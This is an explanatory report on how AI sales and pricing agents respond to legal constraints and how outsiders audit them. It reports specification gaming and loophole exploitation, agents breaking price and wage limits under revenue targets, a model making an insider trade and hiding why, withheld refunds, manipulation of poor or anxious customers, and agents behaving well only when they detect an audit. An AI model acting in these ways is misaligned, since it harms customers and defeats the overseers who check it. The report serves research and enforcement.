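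The burden of proof determines what an agent may do when the evidence is uncertain. EDRi wants traders to have to prove that their designs are fair. In the small experiment with the false deadline, the confidence interval for *D* ran from 1 to 29 points. Suppose the blacklist didn't cover that claim but the law allowed a distortion of at most 5 points. If the authority had to prove a violation, it would fail because the true effect might be as low as 1 point, so the agent could keep the page. If the seller had to prove compliance, it would fail because the effect might be as high as 29 points, so the agent would have to remove the page.

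## What does an agent do when it is optimized under such a rule?

The agent looks for the most profitable conduct that the rule allows. If its training merely penalizes violations, it also breaks the rule whenever the profit exceeds the penalty. How much harm follows depends on how engineers build the rule into the agent, how often authorities punish violations, and what the agent controls besides the price.

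### Penalties and filters

Suppose the law forbids charging anyone more than $10 because of their personal data. In the original market, the agent would earn $10 more from each of the forty high payers by charging them $20. The simplest way to discourage this is to subtract a fixed penalty, *λ*, from the agent's reward for every unlawful price. If the agent charges *k* of the high payers $20, its reward from 100 shoppers is

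$$1{,}000 + 10k - \lambda k$$

A fixed penalty per violation doesn't limit the number of violations. If the penalty is $5, the agent still profits from each violation, so it shows all forty customers the $20 price. A $12 penalty stops it, because each violation is worth only $10. But if those customers later become willing to pay $25, each violation is worth $15 and the agent starts again.

The adjustable penalty used in constrained reinforcement learning, known as the Lagrangian method, can fall as well as rise. If *d* is the number of violations allowed per 100 shoppers and *η* sets the size of each adjustment, then after every round of training

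$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \lambda + \eta\,(k-d)\big)$$

If the limit is ten, *η* = 0.1 and the penalty starts at zero, the agent charges all forty high payers $20 for four rounds, while the penalty rises by $3 a round to $12. The agent then stops, and the penalty falls by $1 a round until it reaches $9 and violations are profitable again. From then on, the agent repeats a cycle of one round with forty violations and three with none (assuming it obeys when both choices pay the same). The average is exactly ten, but every fourth round has four times the permitted number.

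Similar problems occur in real training. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* that the classical Lagrangian method oscillates and often breaks its limits. Their variant reduced violations by up to 74%.

A complete ban sets *d* to zero. In the example, the penalty then rises by $4 a round, and the agent charges 120 unlawful prices over three rounds before it stops for good. Training in a simulated shop would keep those prices from harming anyone, but in a real shop each would be a violation. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that Lagrangian methods don't guarantee zero violations during learning. A more complicated method, Constrained Policy Optimization, estimates how each change to the agent will affect reward and violations, and shrinks the change if it would break the limit. According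 to Kushwaha and colleagues, this keeps the agent close to the limit throughout training, though still only on average across its actions.

A filter that blocks forbidden actions would change a proposed price of $20 to $10. It is guaranteed to prevent violations from the first customer onward, but only those it can detect.

A good filter also blocks actions that would later leave the agent with no safe option. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) describes such filters. For example, if a seller has advertised a $10 price for the whole week, its agent shouldn't tell a shopper that the price ends tonight, because tomorrow it would have to break one of the two promises. The paper also proves that an agent behind a filter can eventually perform as well as possible within the safety limits, provided the filter doesn't block too much. This benefits sellers, but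 it also means the agent can learn to exploit whatever the filter misses.

### When a fine becomes a price

O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Law-Following AI*, compare an agent that treats fines as an expense to the "bad man" described by the judge Oliver Wendell Holmes, who obeys the law only when the likely punishment outweighs the gain. If a violation gains *g*, the fine is *F* and authorities punish a share *q* of violations, the bad man obeys when

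$$qF > g \quad\text{or, equivalently,}\quad q > g/F$$

The table applies this to the $10 gain from each high payer. The state penalties come from Wilson Sonsini's *New York Legislature Passes Ban on Personalized Pricing* (2026) and Morgan Lewis' *Maryland Enacts HB 895 Becoming First State to Restrict Personalized Pricing* (2026).

| Law | Maximum fine per violation | Share of violations that authorities must punish |
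|---|---|---|
| New York City bill | $1,000 | More than 1 in 100 |
| One Fair Price Act, first violation | $5,000 | More than 1 in 500 |
| Maryland food-pricing law, first violation | $10,000 | More than 1 in 1,000 |
| One Fair Price Act, later violations | $20,000 | More than 1 in 2,000 |
| Maryland food-pricing law, repeat violators | $25,000 | More than 1 in 2,500 |

These shares assume that each overcharged customer counts as a separate violation, and Morgan Lewis says there could be disputes about how Maryland's penalties apply. If a court treated a whole pricing campaign as one violation, a seller that overcharged 400,000 people by $10 would gain $4 million and could easily afford any fine in the table. The One Fair Price Act's alternative penalty, the profits from the violation, wouldn't solve this, because a seller that loses only those profits when caught, and isn't always caught,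 still profits on average.

A cure period can remove the deterrent entirely. Maryland must notify a company and give it 45 days to correct a violation, and Greenberg Traurig's *Algorithmic Pricing Under Fire* explains that a timely cure bars enforcement for that violation. Suppose a shop with 100 such customers a day gets its first notice after 300 days and stops on the last day allowed. It has earned an extra $138,000 and pays no fine. The shop would lose most of that gain if the cure included refunds, but would keep all of it if it only had to stop. BCLP's *Maryland Gets Crabby with Surveillance Pricing* expects warning letters before any extensive litigation.

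Sellers can face private claims as well as fines. The news site Forkast reports that New Jersey's law exposes sellers to treble damages. A customer overcharged by $10 would get $30, so damages alone would deter the seller if more than one in three victims collected. Few people would sue over $10, but a class action could cover all of them.

Bad publicity can also cost more than a fine. If exposure cut the same shop's lawful revenue by a fifth for a year, the shop would lose $73,000, about what it gains from six months of overcharging. That loss would deter a seller that expected to be found out in less than six months.

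A court can also order the seller to stop and penalize it further if it disobeys. O'Keefe and colleagues reply that an injunction doesn't change the basic calculation for an agent that isn't designed to obey it. Such an agent will still break the law if it can do so without putting its owner at risk.

This reply is right about the agent but leaves out the managers who choose its constraints. A company that fears a lawsuit can install a filter, which doesn't weigh gains against fines. Liability may or may not give companies enough reason to install one. *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports that some participants thought it could, while others doubted that insurers would price the risk accurately. Insurance doesn't seem to have improved companies' cybersecurity much.

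### Keeping to the wording

An agent can follow a rule and still defeat the rule's purpose, which computer scientists call specification gaming. The seller that sets a $20 standard price and hands out $10 "discounts" is one example. *Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes* (2025) gives a smaller one, in which a model has the goal of saving paper and someone asks it to refill a printer. One model chose to add two sheets, reasoning that this fitted its goal "while technically not complying".

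*Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (Liu, Mou and colleagues, 2026) tested whether training encourages a model to exploit loopholes. The researchers took 32 real sets of rules whose loopholes authorities or companies had later closed, removed the corrections, and rewarded a language model for doing well under the original rules. Nobody told the model to look for loopholes. Whenever it found one, the researchers added a rule against it and continued training. The model's strategies matched 61% of the historical corrections.

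In one environment, the model played a traveler looking for cheap flights. It suggested "hidden city" tickets, where a passenger books a longer, cheaper route and gets off at the stopover. It also recommended carrying only hand luggage and keeping frequent-flyer accounts separate from these bookings, which would make the trick harder to stop. This plan matched nine of the ten corrections for that environment.

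The 61% figure overstates what the training added. Sampling the same number of answers from the model before this training matched 54%, perhaps because its earlier training data already described many of these loopholes. Multiplying the penalties in the scoring by up to 20 delayed the first loophole but had little effect on how many the model eventually found. Over longer training, its strategies often kept the same trick while sounding more compliant with the new rules. All of this happened in simulations scored by another language model, so it shows how gaming can develop but not how often it happens in business.

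### From price to fees, refunds and persuasion

A price rule limits only one of the things a selling agent controls. An unconstrained agent might already use hidden fees or long cancellation processes, but limiting the price gives it more reason to. A well-informed shopper who pays $20 for a subscription they value at $20 has no surplus left for the agent to capture through a fee, but if the rule limits the price to $10, the same shopper has $10 of surplus left.

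The table shows how an agent that must charge everyone $10 might recover some of the lost $400 from the high payers. The amounts are made up, but each tactic resembles a documented one.

| Channel | What the agent does | Extra revenue | Documented example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking | Lists a barely better $20 plan first; 25 people choose it | $250 | Chinese ticket sellers steered users to longer journeys than they needed |
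| Fees | Adds a $5 charge at checkout; 30 people pay it | $150 | StubHub showed fees late and buyers spent more |
| Refunds | Ignores 12 justified requests for $10 | $120 | Claude Opus 5 paid almost no refunds in a simulated shop |
| Cancellation | Adds steps that delay all forty by a month | $400 | Amazon allegedly made Prime members click through four pages |
| Persuasion | Talks 20 people into a useless $10 extra | $200 | Models trained on simulated sales made more deceptive pitches |

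These examples show that the channels exist, but not that a price rule made anyone switch to them. Closer evidence comes from the Chinese sellers that keep regular customers out of promotions or send some buyers worse goods. Both tactics would get around a rule that compares only list prices, although sellers may have had other reasons to adopt them.

A program can apply part of the proposed Digital Fairness Act's ban on evasion by placing several channels under one limit:

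$$p_i + f_i + m_i + w_i \le \$10 \quad \text{for every shopper } i$$

Here *fᵢ* is the total added fees, *mᵢ* is what the shopper pays after first trying to cancel, and *wᵢ* is any refund the seller owes but withholds. Moving money from the price to a fee no longer helps the agent. But someone must decide which refunds the seller owes, and the formula doesn't cover the $20 plan or the useless extra. Including them would stop customers from buying a better plan they really wanted.

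Engineers could also train one agent with the price rule and another without it, then compare them. If canceling takes two steps with the unconstrained agent and six with the constrained one, the rule has probably led the agent to exploit customers through cancellation instead of price. The comparison would miss the problem if both agents required six steps.

Asking the agent whether its plan defeats the purpose of the rule can miss many loopholes. When Liu and colleagues tried it, the model flagged only 37% of the loopholes it had found. It was good at spotting those described in legal or ethical terms but often missed procedural ones, such as gaps between two institutions' rules. A slow refund process is also a procedural loophole.

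### Telling the agent to obey the law

A language-model agent can also read the law, or at least an instruction to follow it, but it may not obey when doing so conflicts with its target. *When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm* (Ling, Han and Wang, 2026) tested eight models on 828 economic tasks with rules they could break, such as minimum wages, price ceilings and duties to disclose fees. Between 8.5% and 40.6% of the models' actions broke these rules. The study did not include the newest models available today.

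Violations were especially common when the goal conflicted directly with a legal limit. On a simulated sales platform, where agents had to raise revenue under a price ceiling, seven of the models broke the rules in 46% of actions on average, with rates ranging from 7.8% to 75%.

Models sometimes broke a rule more often when given a target than when asked directly to break the rule. None exceeded a limit on the size of an investment when users asked them to, but two did so in 92% and 94% of cases when given only a target return. A filter for improper requests would not have flagged the instructions that gave only a target.

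Ling and colleagues also ran agents for 30 periods while raising their targets in steps. In the investment task, every model obeyed the limit during the first ten periods. Once no lawful trade could meet the target, the average violation rate jumped to 87.5%, while agents with an unchanged target continued to obey. In the wage task, five of the eight models paid less than the legal minimum once they could not meet the cost target otherwise. But on the sales platform, rising targets made no difference for seven of the eight.

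The investment and wage results show the risk of setting impossible targets. In the running example, if lawful prices can bring in only $1,000 from every 100 shoppers, a seller that demands $1,400 leaves its agent no honest way to succeed. Compliance with one kind of rule is also weak evidence of compliance with another. GLM-5 had the lowest overall violation rate of the eight models but the highest rate of misusing private information, at 41.7% of the actions that tested this. It might therefore respect a price ceiling and still break a data-use rule.

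Agents may recognize that an action is unethical and take it anyway. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) put models under pressure to meet performance targets in 40 scenarios, and the models often judged their own conduct unethical afterwards. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026) suggests that knowing a rule may not be enough to make agents follow it, because agents in its business setting weighed choosing a certified supplier against saving the company money. The paper also cites an earlier experiment in which GPT-4, under pressure from a manager, made an illegal insider trade and then hid the reason.

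A seller can test whether legal instructions make its own agent more likely to comply with the law. *EU-Agent-Bench* (Lichkovski, Ibrahim and Müller, 2025) gives an agent ordinary requests that it can carry out lawfully or unlawfully, and compares its actions with and without the relevant EU legislation and an instruction to comply. The same comparison would work for a pricing agent, as long as the test included a demanding revenue target.

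### Law-following agents and vague standards

O'Keefe and colleagues want developers to go further and build agents that refuse illegal actions even when these would benefit their owners. Such an agent would treat the law itself as a reason to act, an attitude that H. L. A. Hart called the internal point of view. It would look up the relevant laws, reason about them in ordinary language and consult lawyers in hard cases. O'Keefe and colleagues also propose placing legal duties directly on AI agents, which the law doesn't currently do.

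*The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025), a critical evaluation of the proposal, traces the idea of law-following AI to the law governing people who act for others. An employee who commits fraud for an employer is still responsible for it, which makes it harder for employers to profit from harm they delegate. An AI agent without duties of its own removes that check. The case for law-following AI is strongest for agents used by governments, since officials and the state are often immune from lawsuits. A shop has no such immunity, so ordinary liability may deter more of the harm there.

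Kolt and colleagues see obeying the law as a minimum, not a complete guide to good behavior. They suggest that agents may need to learn accepted methods of legal reasoning as well as rules to respect a law's purpose. Lawyers already have rules of this kind, such as the ban on frivolous claims.

The main objection is that standards such as "unfair" or "appreciably impair" need a judge, and an agent that applies them to its own sales page is judging a case in which its owner has a financial interest. O'Keefe and colleagues add in their workshop proceedings that somebody must choose whether agents follow a law's text or its purpose, and how they resolve doubts when a rule divides money between consumers and companies. If the seller makes those choices, it will probably favor itself.

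Language models can imitate human judgments fairly well, but that may not help shoppers. In a negligence study described in the proceedings, both models and human jurors gave more weight to how common a precaution was than to its cost and effectiveness. An agent that reasoned the same way might treat hidden fees as acceptable because most of its competitors use them.

Defenders of vague standards reply that vagueness makes them harder to game. Suppose each percentage point by which a page distorts sales earns the seller $100, the most manipulative page distorts sales by 10 points, and exceeding the legal limit always brings a $1,000 penalty. If the published limit were 5 points, the agent would choose a page that distorts sales by exactly 5. If a court were instead equally likely to set the limit anywhere between 4 and 6 points, each point in that range would add $100 in revenue and $500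 in expected penalties, so the agent would stop at 4.

This works only if violations are likely to be costly. If the authorities catch one offender in ten, the expected penalty is at most $100. The agent then earns the most by choosing the full 10 points, whether the limit is vague or precise.

An agent designed to respect the law for its own sake would behave better in that case, but developers still need a way to reward good judgment during training. If another language model grades the agent, the agent may instead learn to sound lawful, as the model did in the loophole experiment. Human lawyers are harder to replace in doubtful cases, but they are slow and expensive. A seller can afford to have a lawyer review a cancellation page that thousands of customers will see, but not every sentence its sales agent writes.

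## How can outsiders check whether an agent complies?

Outsiders can often show that a seller treats customers differently, but they usually need the seller's own records to show why. In the best-known recent attempt, volunteers checking grocery prices on Instacart found large differences but no clear sign that personal data had caused them.

### Five prices for a dozen eggs

In September 2025, Consumer Reports and two advocacy groups had volunteers fill Instacart baskets at the same moment, using a method described in Groundwork Collaborative's *Same Cart Different Price* (2025). In each of five tests, the shoppers chose the same store, added the same 18 to 20 items for pickup, and sent in screenshots without paying. Choosing pickup ruled out delivery costs as an explanation for any price differences. Of the 437 people who took part, 193 sent usable results.

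At one Safeway in Washington, D.C., a dozen eggs had five prices between $3.99 and $4.79. Across all the tests, 74% of items had more than one price. For those items, the highest price was on average 13% above the lowest, and the largest gap was 23%. Some shoppers also saw the same sale price next to different "original" prices. A bottle of ketchup cost everyone $4.99, but the crossed-out price ranged from $5.29 to $5.59, a difference that testers could not have found by comparing only final prices.

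Instacart replied that it had assigned customers to price tests at random, by product category and store, and that neither it nor the retailers used personal data to set item prices. Random tests would produce this kind of price spread. The researchers found that neither demographics nor past use of Instacart explained who saw higher prices, which is consistent with random assignment.

The analysis doesn't prove the company's account, however. The sample was small, and the researchers had shopping histories for only some of the tests. The analysis didn't include how close customers were to a competing store, although Instacart advertises that retailers can use this to target offers. The company also told the researchers that food brands might use behavioral data to decide on discounts.

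Groundwork's estimate that the differences could cost a family of four about $1,200 a year is weaker than its price data. Groundwork applied the average variation in basket totals, 7%, to a year's groceries, which assumes that one family always saw the highest total and another always the lowest. If Instacart reassigned families for each short test, most of the difference would cancel out.

According to PBS, Instacart had offered the pricing tests to retailers since 2023 and declined to say how many customers they affected. Instacart ended the tests on 22 December 2025. Consumer Reports' *Instacart Stops Pricing Tests on Its Platform Amid Outrage From Customers* says that retailers and brands may still test promotions and discounts, so customers can still pay different amounts.

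New York's attorney general, Letitia James, then asked Instacart for what the volunteers couldn't observe. According to Subscription Insider's *NY AG Demands Instacart Document "Price Experiments"* (2026), she demanded to know when each price experiment ran, how Instacart chose the shoppers, what it changed, whether it used customer data, and how the experiment affected what people paid. She also demanded screenshots of every step from the first price to the payment, and objected that Instacart had put its notice about personal data behind a fine-print link. Instacart said it complied fully with the state's disclosure law (Godoy, *New York AG Demands Instacart Hand Over Information About Price Tests*, 2026).

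### What each method can prove

| Method | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Paired test accounts | Whether changing one characteristic changes the price or page | How the agent treats real customers with long histories |
| Data donated by customers | What real people saw and paid | Which difference between them caused the different prices |
| Logs and experiment records | What data the agent received and what it chose | What customers understood, and anything the seller didn't record |
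| Queries to the model | How the agent's answer changes when one fact changes | Whether the live shop uses the same model and settings |

Outsiders can compare the prices offered to paired accounts, which differ in only one respect, such as the type of phone. One pair is not enough if the seller also tests prices at random. If it shows $20 to half its visitors and $10 to the rest, two identical accounts will get different prices half the time. With 100 accounts on new phones and 100 on old ones, about 50 in each group would get the $20 price from random testing alone. If 70 of the accounts on new phones and 40 of those on old ones get the higher price, the phone is almost certainly the reason.

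The auditor also has to count accounts rather than products. Instacart's shoppers fell into groups, and shoppers in the same group saw identical prices for the whole basket, so the prices of twenty items from one shopper are not twenty independent observations.

Donated data come from accounts with real purchase histories, which test accounts lack. Some privacy laws let customers request their own data, but companies can make this difficult. *On the Suitability of LLM-Driven Agents for Dark Pattern Audits* (Sun, Vekaria and Nithyanand, 2026) studied the procedures for such requests at data brokers registered in California. In a sample checked by hand, 56% put up unnecessary barriers, such as demanding more identification than the request needed. Shops may be more cooperative than data brokers, but a study that relies on donations will still lose participants at every step.

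Logs are the best evidence of whether an agent complies with a data-use rule. If forbidden data appear among the agent's logged inputs, the auditor doesn't need to infer their use from prices. An agent without those inputs may still be using a proxy, which querying the model can help find.

An auditor with access to the model can request another price for the same customer at the same moment, with one fact changed. With a chat agent, the auditor can also remove the seller's instructions and see what changes. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) made this second comparison with 15 language models in *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*. They recorded which of two options each model recommended without a sales goal, then told it to promote the other one.

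In one example, an airline customer with very little money asks whether to take a $150 voucher or a $420 refund. Without a goal, the model recommended the refund all 20 times. When told to promote the voucher, the model gave the customer's lack of money as a reason to take it.

Jiang and colleagues ran each conversation again with a customer who said the opposite, for instance that money was no issue. If *e* is the share of replies that use the customer's situation to push the sale, the extra exploitation of poor customers is

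$$\tau = (e_{\text{goal, poor}} - e_{\text{no goal, poor}}) - (e_{\text{goal, rich}} - e_{\text{no goal, rich}})$$

The second bracket removes the goal's effect on customers who aren't short of money. Across nine openly available models, *τ* was 10.4 percentage points for lack of money and 6.7 points for anxiety. The models did not single out customers who said they knew little about the subject. Of all 15 models, only GPT-6.1 Sol almost never promoted the seller's option.

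### How many people a test needs

An auditor can read a price directly, but measuring how a page design changes what people buy takes a large sample. Suppose 10% of visitors buy from a plain page and 12% buy from a page with a countdown. The number of people who must see each page is

$$n = \frac{(z_{\alpha/2}+z_{\beta})^2\,[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)]}{(p_1-p_2)^2} = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(0.09+0.1056)}{0.02^2} \approx 3{,}800$$

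Here *p₁* and *p₂* are the two purchase rates. The 1.96 limits the risk of reporting a nonexistent effect to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real one.

To measure the same two-point effect among only the most vulnerable 2% of visitors, the auditor needs 3,800 of them per page. If the auditor can't identify them in advance, the test needs about 380,000 visitors in total. A large shop may have that many in a few days, but a consumer group can't recruit them. If the Instacart study had split its 193 participants between two page designs instead, it could have reliably detected only a jump from 10% to about 25%.

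### Automated detectors and human raters

Software can examine many more pages than people can. Sun and colleagues built an auditing agent on GPT-5, which newer models have surpassed, and had it work through the data brokers' procedures. It correctly judged whether a particular dark pattern was present 86.7% of the time. A program that never reported a dark pattern would have scored about 68%, because roughly two-thirds of the possible patterns were absent. Before they gave the agent worked examples, it scored only 70.8%.

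When the agent reported a dark pattern, it was right 88% of the time, but it missed about a quarter of those present. It found 91% of the unnecessary steps but only 41% of the cases of hidden information, which was among the most effective techniques in Luguri and Strahilevitz's experiments. It also failed to finish 19% of the procedures, often because of checks meant to block bots. If the unfinished procedures contained as many dark patterns as the rest, the agent would have found about 60% of the total.

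*DECEPTICON* (2025) also found that language models often miss dark patterns. The models identified a dark pattern at some point in at least 63% of the tasks that contained one. Their accuracy at individual steps ranged from 32% to 71% across models.

Researchers measure a detector's accuracy against human labels, and people disagree too. The usual measure of agreement is Cohen's kappa,

$$\kappa = \frac{A - C}{1 - C}$$

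where *A* is how often two raters agree and *C* is how often they would agree by chance. If both raters call 90% of pages fair, they will agree on 82% by chance alone. Actual agreement of 90% then gives a kappa of only 0.44.

Sun and colleagues' two raters began with an agreement score of 0.52. After discussing their disagreements, they rated another set of sites and reached 0.74, which suggests that published examples from decided cases could make enforcement more consistent. In *Lighting Up or Dimming Down?* (2026), three people rated conversations with a chatbot and averaged 0.39 on a similar measure. Their agreement was 0.63 on whether the chatbot lectured users about their tone, but only 0.11 on flattery. The flattery score was low partly because the raters saw flattery almost everywhere, and the measure discounts agreement expected by chance. Language models used as judges also have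 difficulty with flattery. In *DarkBench*, their agreement with human raters ranged from 0.27 for flattery to 0.98 for harmful content.

### Why conversations are harder to audit than pages

An auditor can save a web page and count the clicks a task takes, but a sales agent writes each customer a new reply that depends on what the customer has already said. An auditor who never mentions money trouble won't find out how the agent exploits it. And if an agent invents a shortage in only one conversation in 1,000, the auditor must read about 3,000 conversations to have a 95% chance of finding at least one case.

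Complaints are a poor way to check compliance, because most customers don't notice when an agent is steering them. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 people choose an e-book from a catalog in which a random fifth of the titles were secretly sponsored. With an ordinary search page, 22.4% chose a sponsored book. With a chatbot that promoted those books, 61.2% did, and participants identified the promoted titles with an average accuracy of 17.9%. Telling the chatbot to conceal its intent reduced that accuracy to 9.5% and the share who chose a sponsored book to 40.7%, which was still higher than with the search page.

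*AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026) asked 150 people to flag manipulative replies during a conversation, and 80% flagged none. The 34 participants in *The Siren Song of LLMs* (2025) recognized the manipulative reply in 82.9% of cases when they could compare it with a neutral one. They were probably more alert because they were being interviewed about the subject, but the comparison must have helped. Customers see only one reply, but an auditor with access to the model can generate a neutral version for comparison.

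Detectors do somewhat better than customers. Jiang and colleagues trained detectors to recognize sales pushes that exploit what a customer has disclosed. On a test set in which half the replies were exploitative, these detectors were right 79% of the time, while general-purpose language models without this training averaged at most 62%.

In a real shop, probably far fewer than half of the replies would be exploitative, and most of the detector's flags would then be false. Suppose 20 of 1,000 replies are exploitative and the detector classifies 79% of each kind correctly. It will flag about 16 of the 20 exploitative replies and about 206 of the other 980. An auditor could use such a detector to decide which replies to read first, but its flags alone can't justify a fine.

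Even a confirmed case of a model pushing an option doesn't show that the seller wanted it to, because models sometimes do this without instructions. When the seller had told the model to hide its goal, detectors trained only on openly stated goals could barely distinguish instructed from uninstructed pushing, scoring 53% where guessing scores 50%. Training them on several styles of instruction raised the score to 84%, but an auditor who could read the seller's instructions wouldn't need a detector.

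### The seller's own experiments

The best evidence of distortion is often in the seller's files. For example, no outsider could have assembled a sample as large as the one StubHub used to test the effect of showing fees late in checkout.

A revenue-optimizing agent also experiments, but unevenly, since it shows each page mostly to the people it expects to respond. Suppose a shop has 1,000 impulsive visitors, 30% of whom buy, and 1,000 careful ones, 10% of whom buy, whichever page they see. The agent shows a countdown to 90% of the impulsive visitors and 10% of the careful ones. The purchase rate is then 28% with the countdown and 12% without it, even though the countdown has no effect. An auditor can correct for this if the log includes *qₜ*, the probability with which the agent chose the page it showed to visitor *t*:

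$$\hat P(\text{buy} \mid a) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \frac{\mathbf{1}[a_t = a]\; y_t}{q_t}$$

For the countdown, this gives (270/0.9 + 10/0.1)/2,000, or 20%, the same as for the plain page. If the seller didn't save the probabilities, nobody can make this correction, and the seller can dismiss a real effect as a difference between customers.

Sellers have good reasons not to run such tests or keep the results. A test showing that a false deadline wins 15 extra sales helps the seller make money, but an authority could also use it to prove distortion. The seller could record only revenue, or delete everything once it has chosen the winning page. A duty to keep the results of every test would forbid that deletion but might make cautious companies run fewer tests. Making sellers prove that their designs are fair, as EDRi proposes, would give them a reason to test, because a seller without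 evidence would have no defense.

### Who can demand the records

US authorities can compel companies to hand over records. According to the law firm Mintz (2025), the FTC sent Instacart a civil investigative demand about its price-testing software, Eversight, separately from the case they settled over delivery fees and memberships. If a company refuses such a demand, the FTC can ask a court to enforce it.

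The House Oversight Committee's *Letter to Instacart* (2026) asked for documents on the company's pricing algorithms, experiments and data sources, including any internal justification for charging people different prices. The committee gave Instacart two weeks to respond, but it would need a subpoena to force an answer. Consumer groups and academics have no comparable power and usually depend on volunteers.

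EU consumer authorities can demand documents and make test purchases under a false identity. Under the Digital Services Act, the Commission can also require very large platforms to explain their algorithms and provide data, and approved researchers can obtain data from them to study systemic risks. These additional rules don't cover mid-sized online shops. In China, companies file some algorithms with the state, but the regulator got much better evidence by reading Trip.com's code during an investigation than it could have from a self-assessment.

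Sellers object that their pricing models are trade secrets. That is a good argument against publishing the models, since competitors could copy them and customers could learn how to qualify for discounts they weren't meant to get, but it is a weaker one against confidential inspection. An auditor can also learn how a price responds to one fact without seeing any code, although anyone allowed unlimited queries could eventually build a copy of the model.

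Privacy is harder to deal with. Sales conversations may mention illness, debt or a divorce, and data protection law generally requires companies to delete personal data they no longer need, but an investigation may need the same data two years later. Sellers could keep a random sample with names removed, but a long conversation can still identify a person. They could also run the auditor's queries on their own computers and release only totals, but the auditor would have to trust them to run the queries properly.

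Monitoring on the customer's side avoids some of this. Poonsiriwong and colleagues built their monitor on an openly available model, partly so that it could eventually run on the customer's device and keep the conversation there. In their experiment, immediate warnings reduced the share of manipulative recommendations people followed from 71.7% to 53.7%.

### Agents that recognize a test

Test accounts and trial conversations are informative only if the agent treats an auditor as it would treat a customer. Models sometimes detect that they are in a simulation, as Fable 5 did in its vending machine simulation. An agent that detected a test could offer the standard price without pressure, then return to its usual conduct with real customers. Nobody would have to program this behavior. An agent that learns from sales might come to treat test accounts differently just because they rarely buy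 anything.

An auditor can look for such a difference by comparing test conversations with real ones that users donate. Suppose reviewers who don't know which is which find no invented shortages in 200 test conversations and eight in 200 real ones. If the agent behaved the same way in both, the chance that all eight would fall among the real conversations is about 1 in 275. But donors must hand over all their conversations, because if they send only the ones that annoyed them, the same gap could appear even though the agent treated everyone alike.
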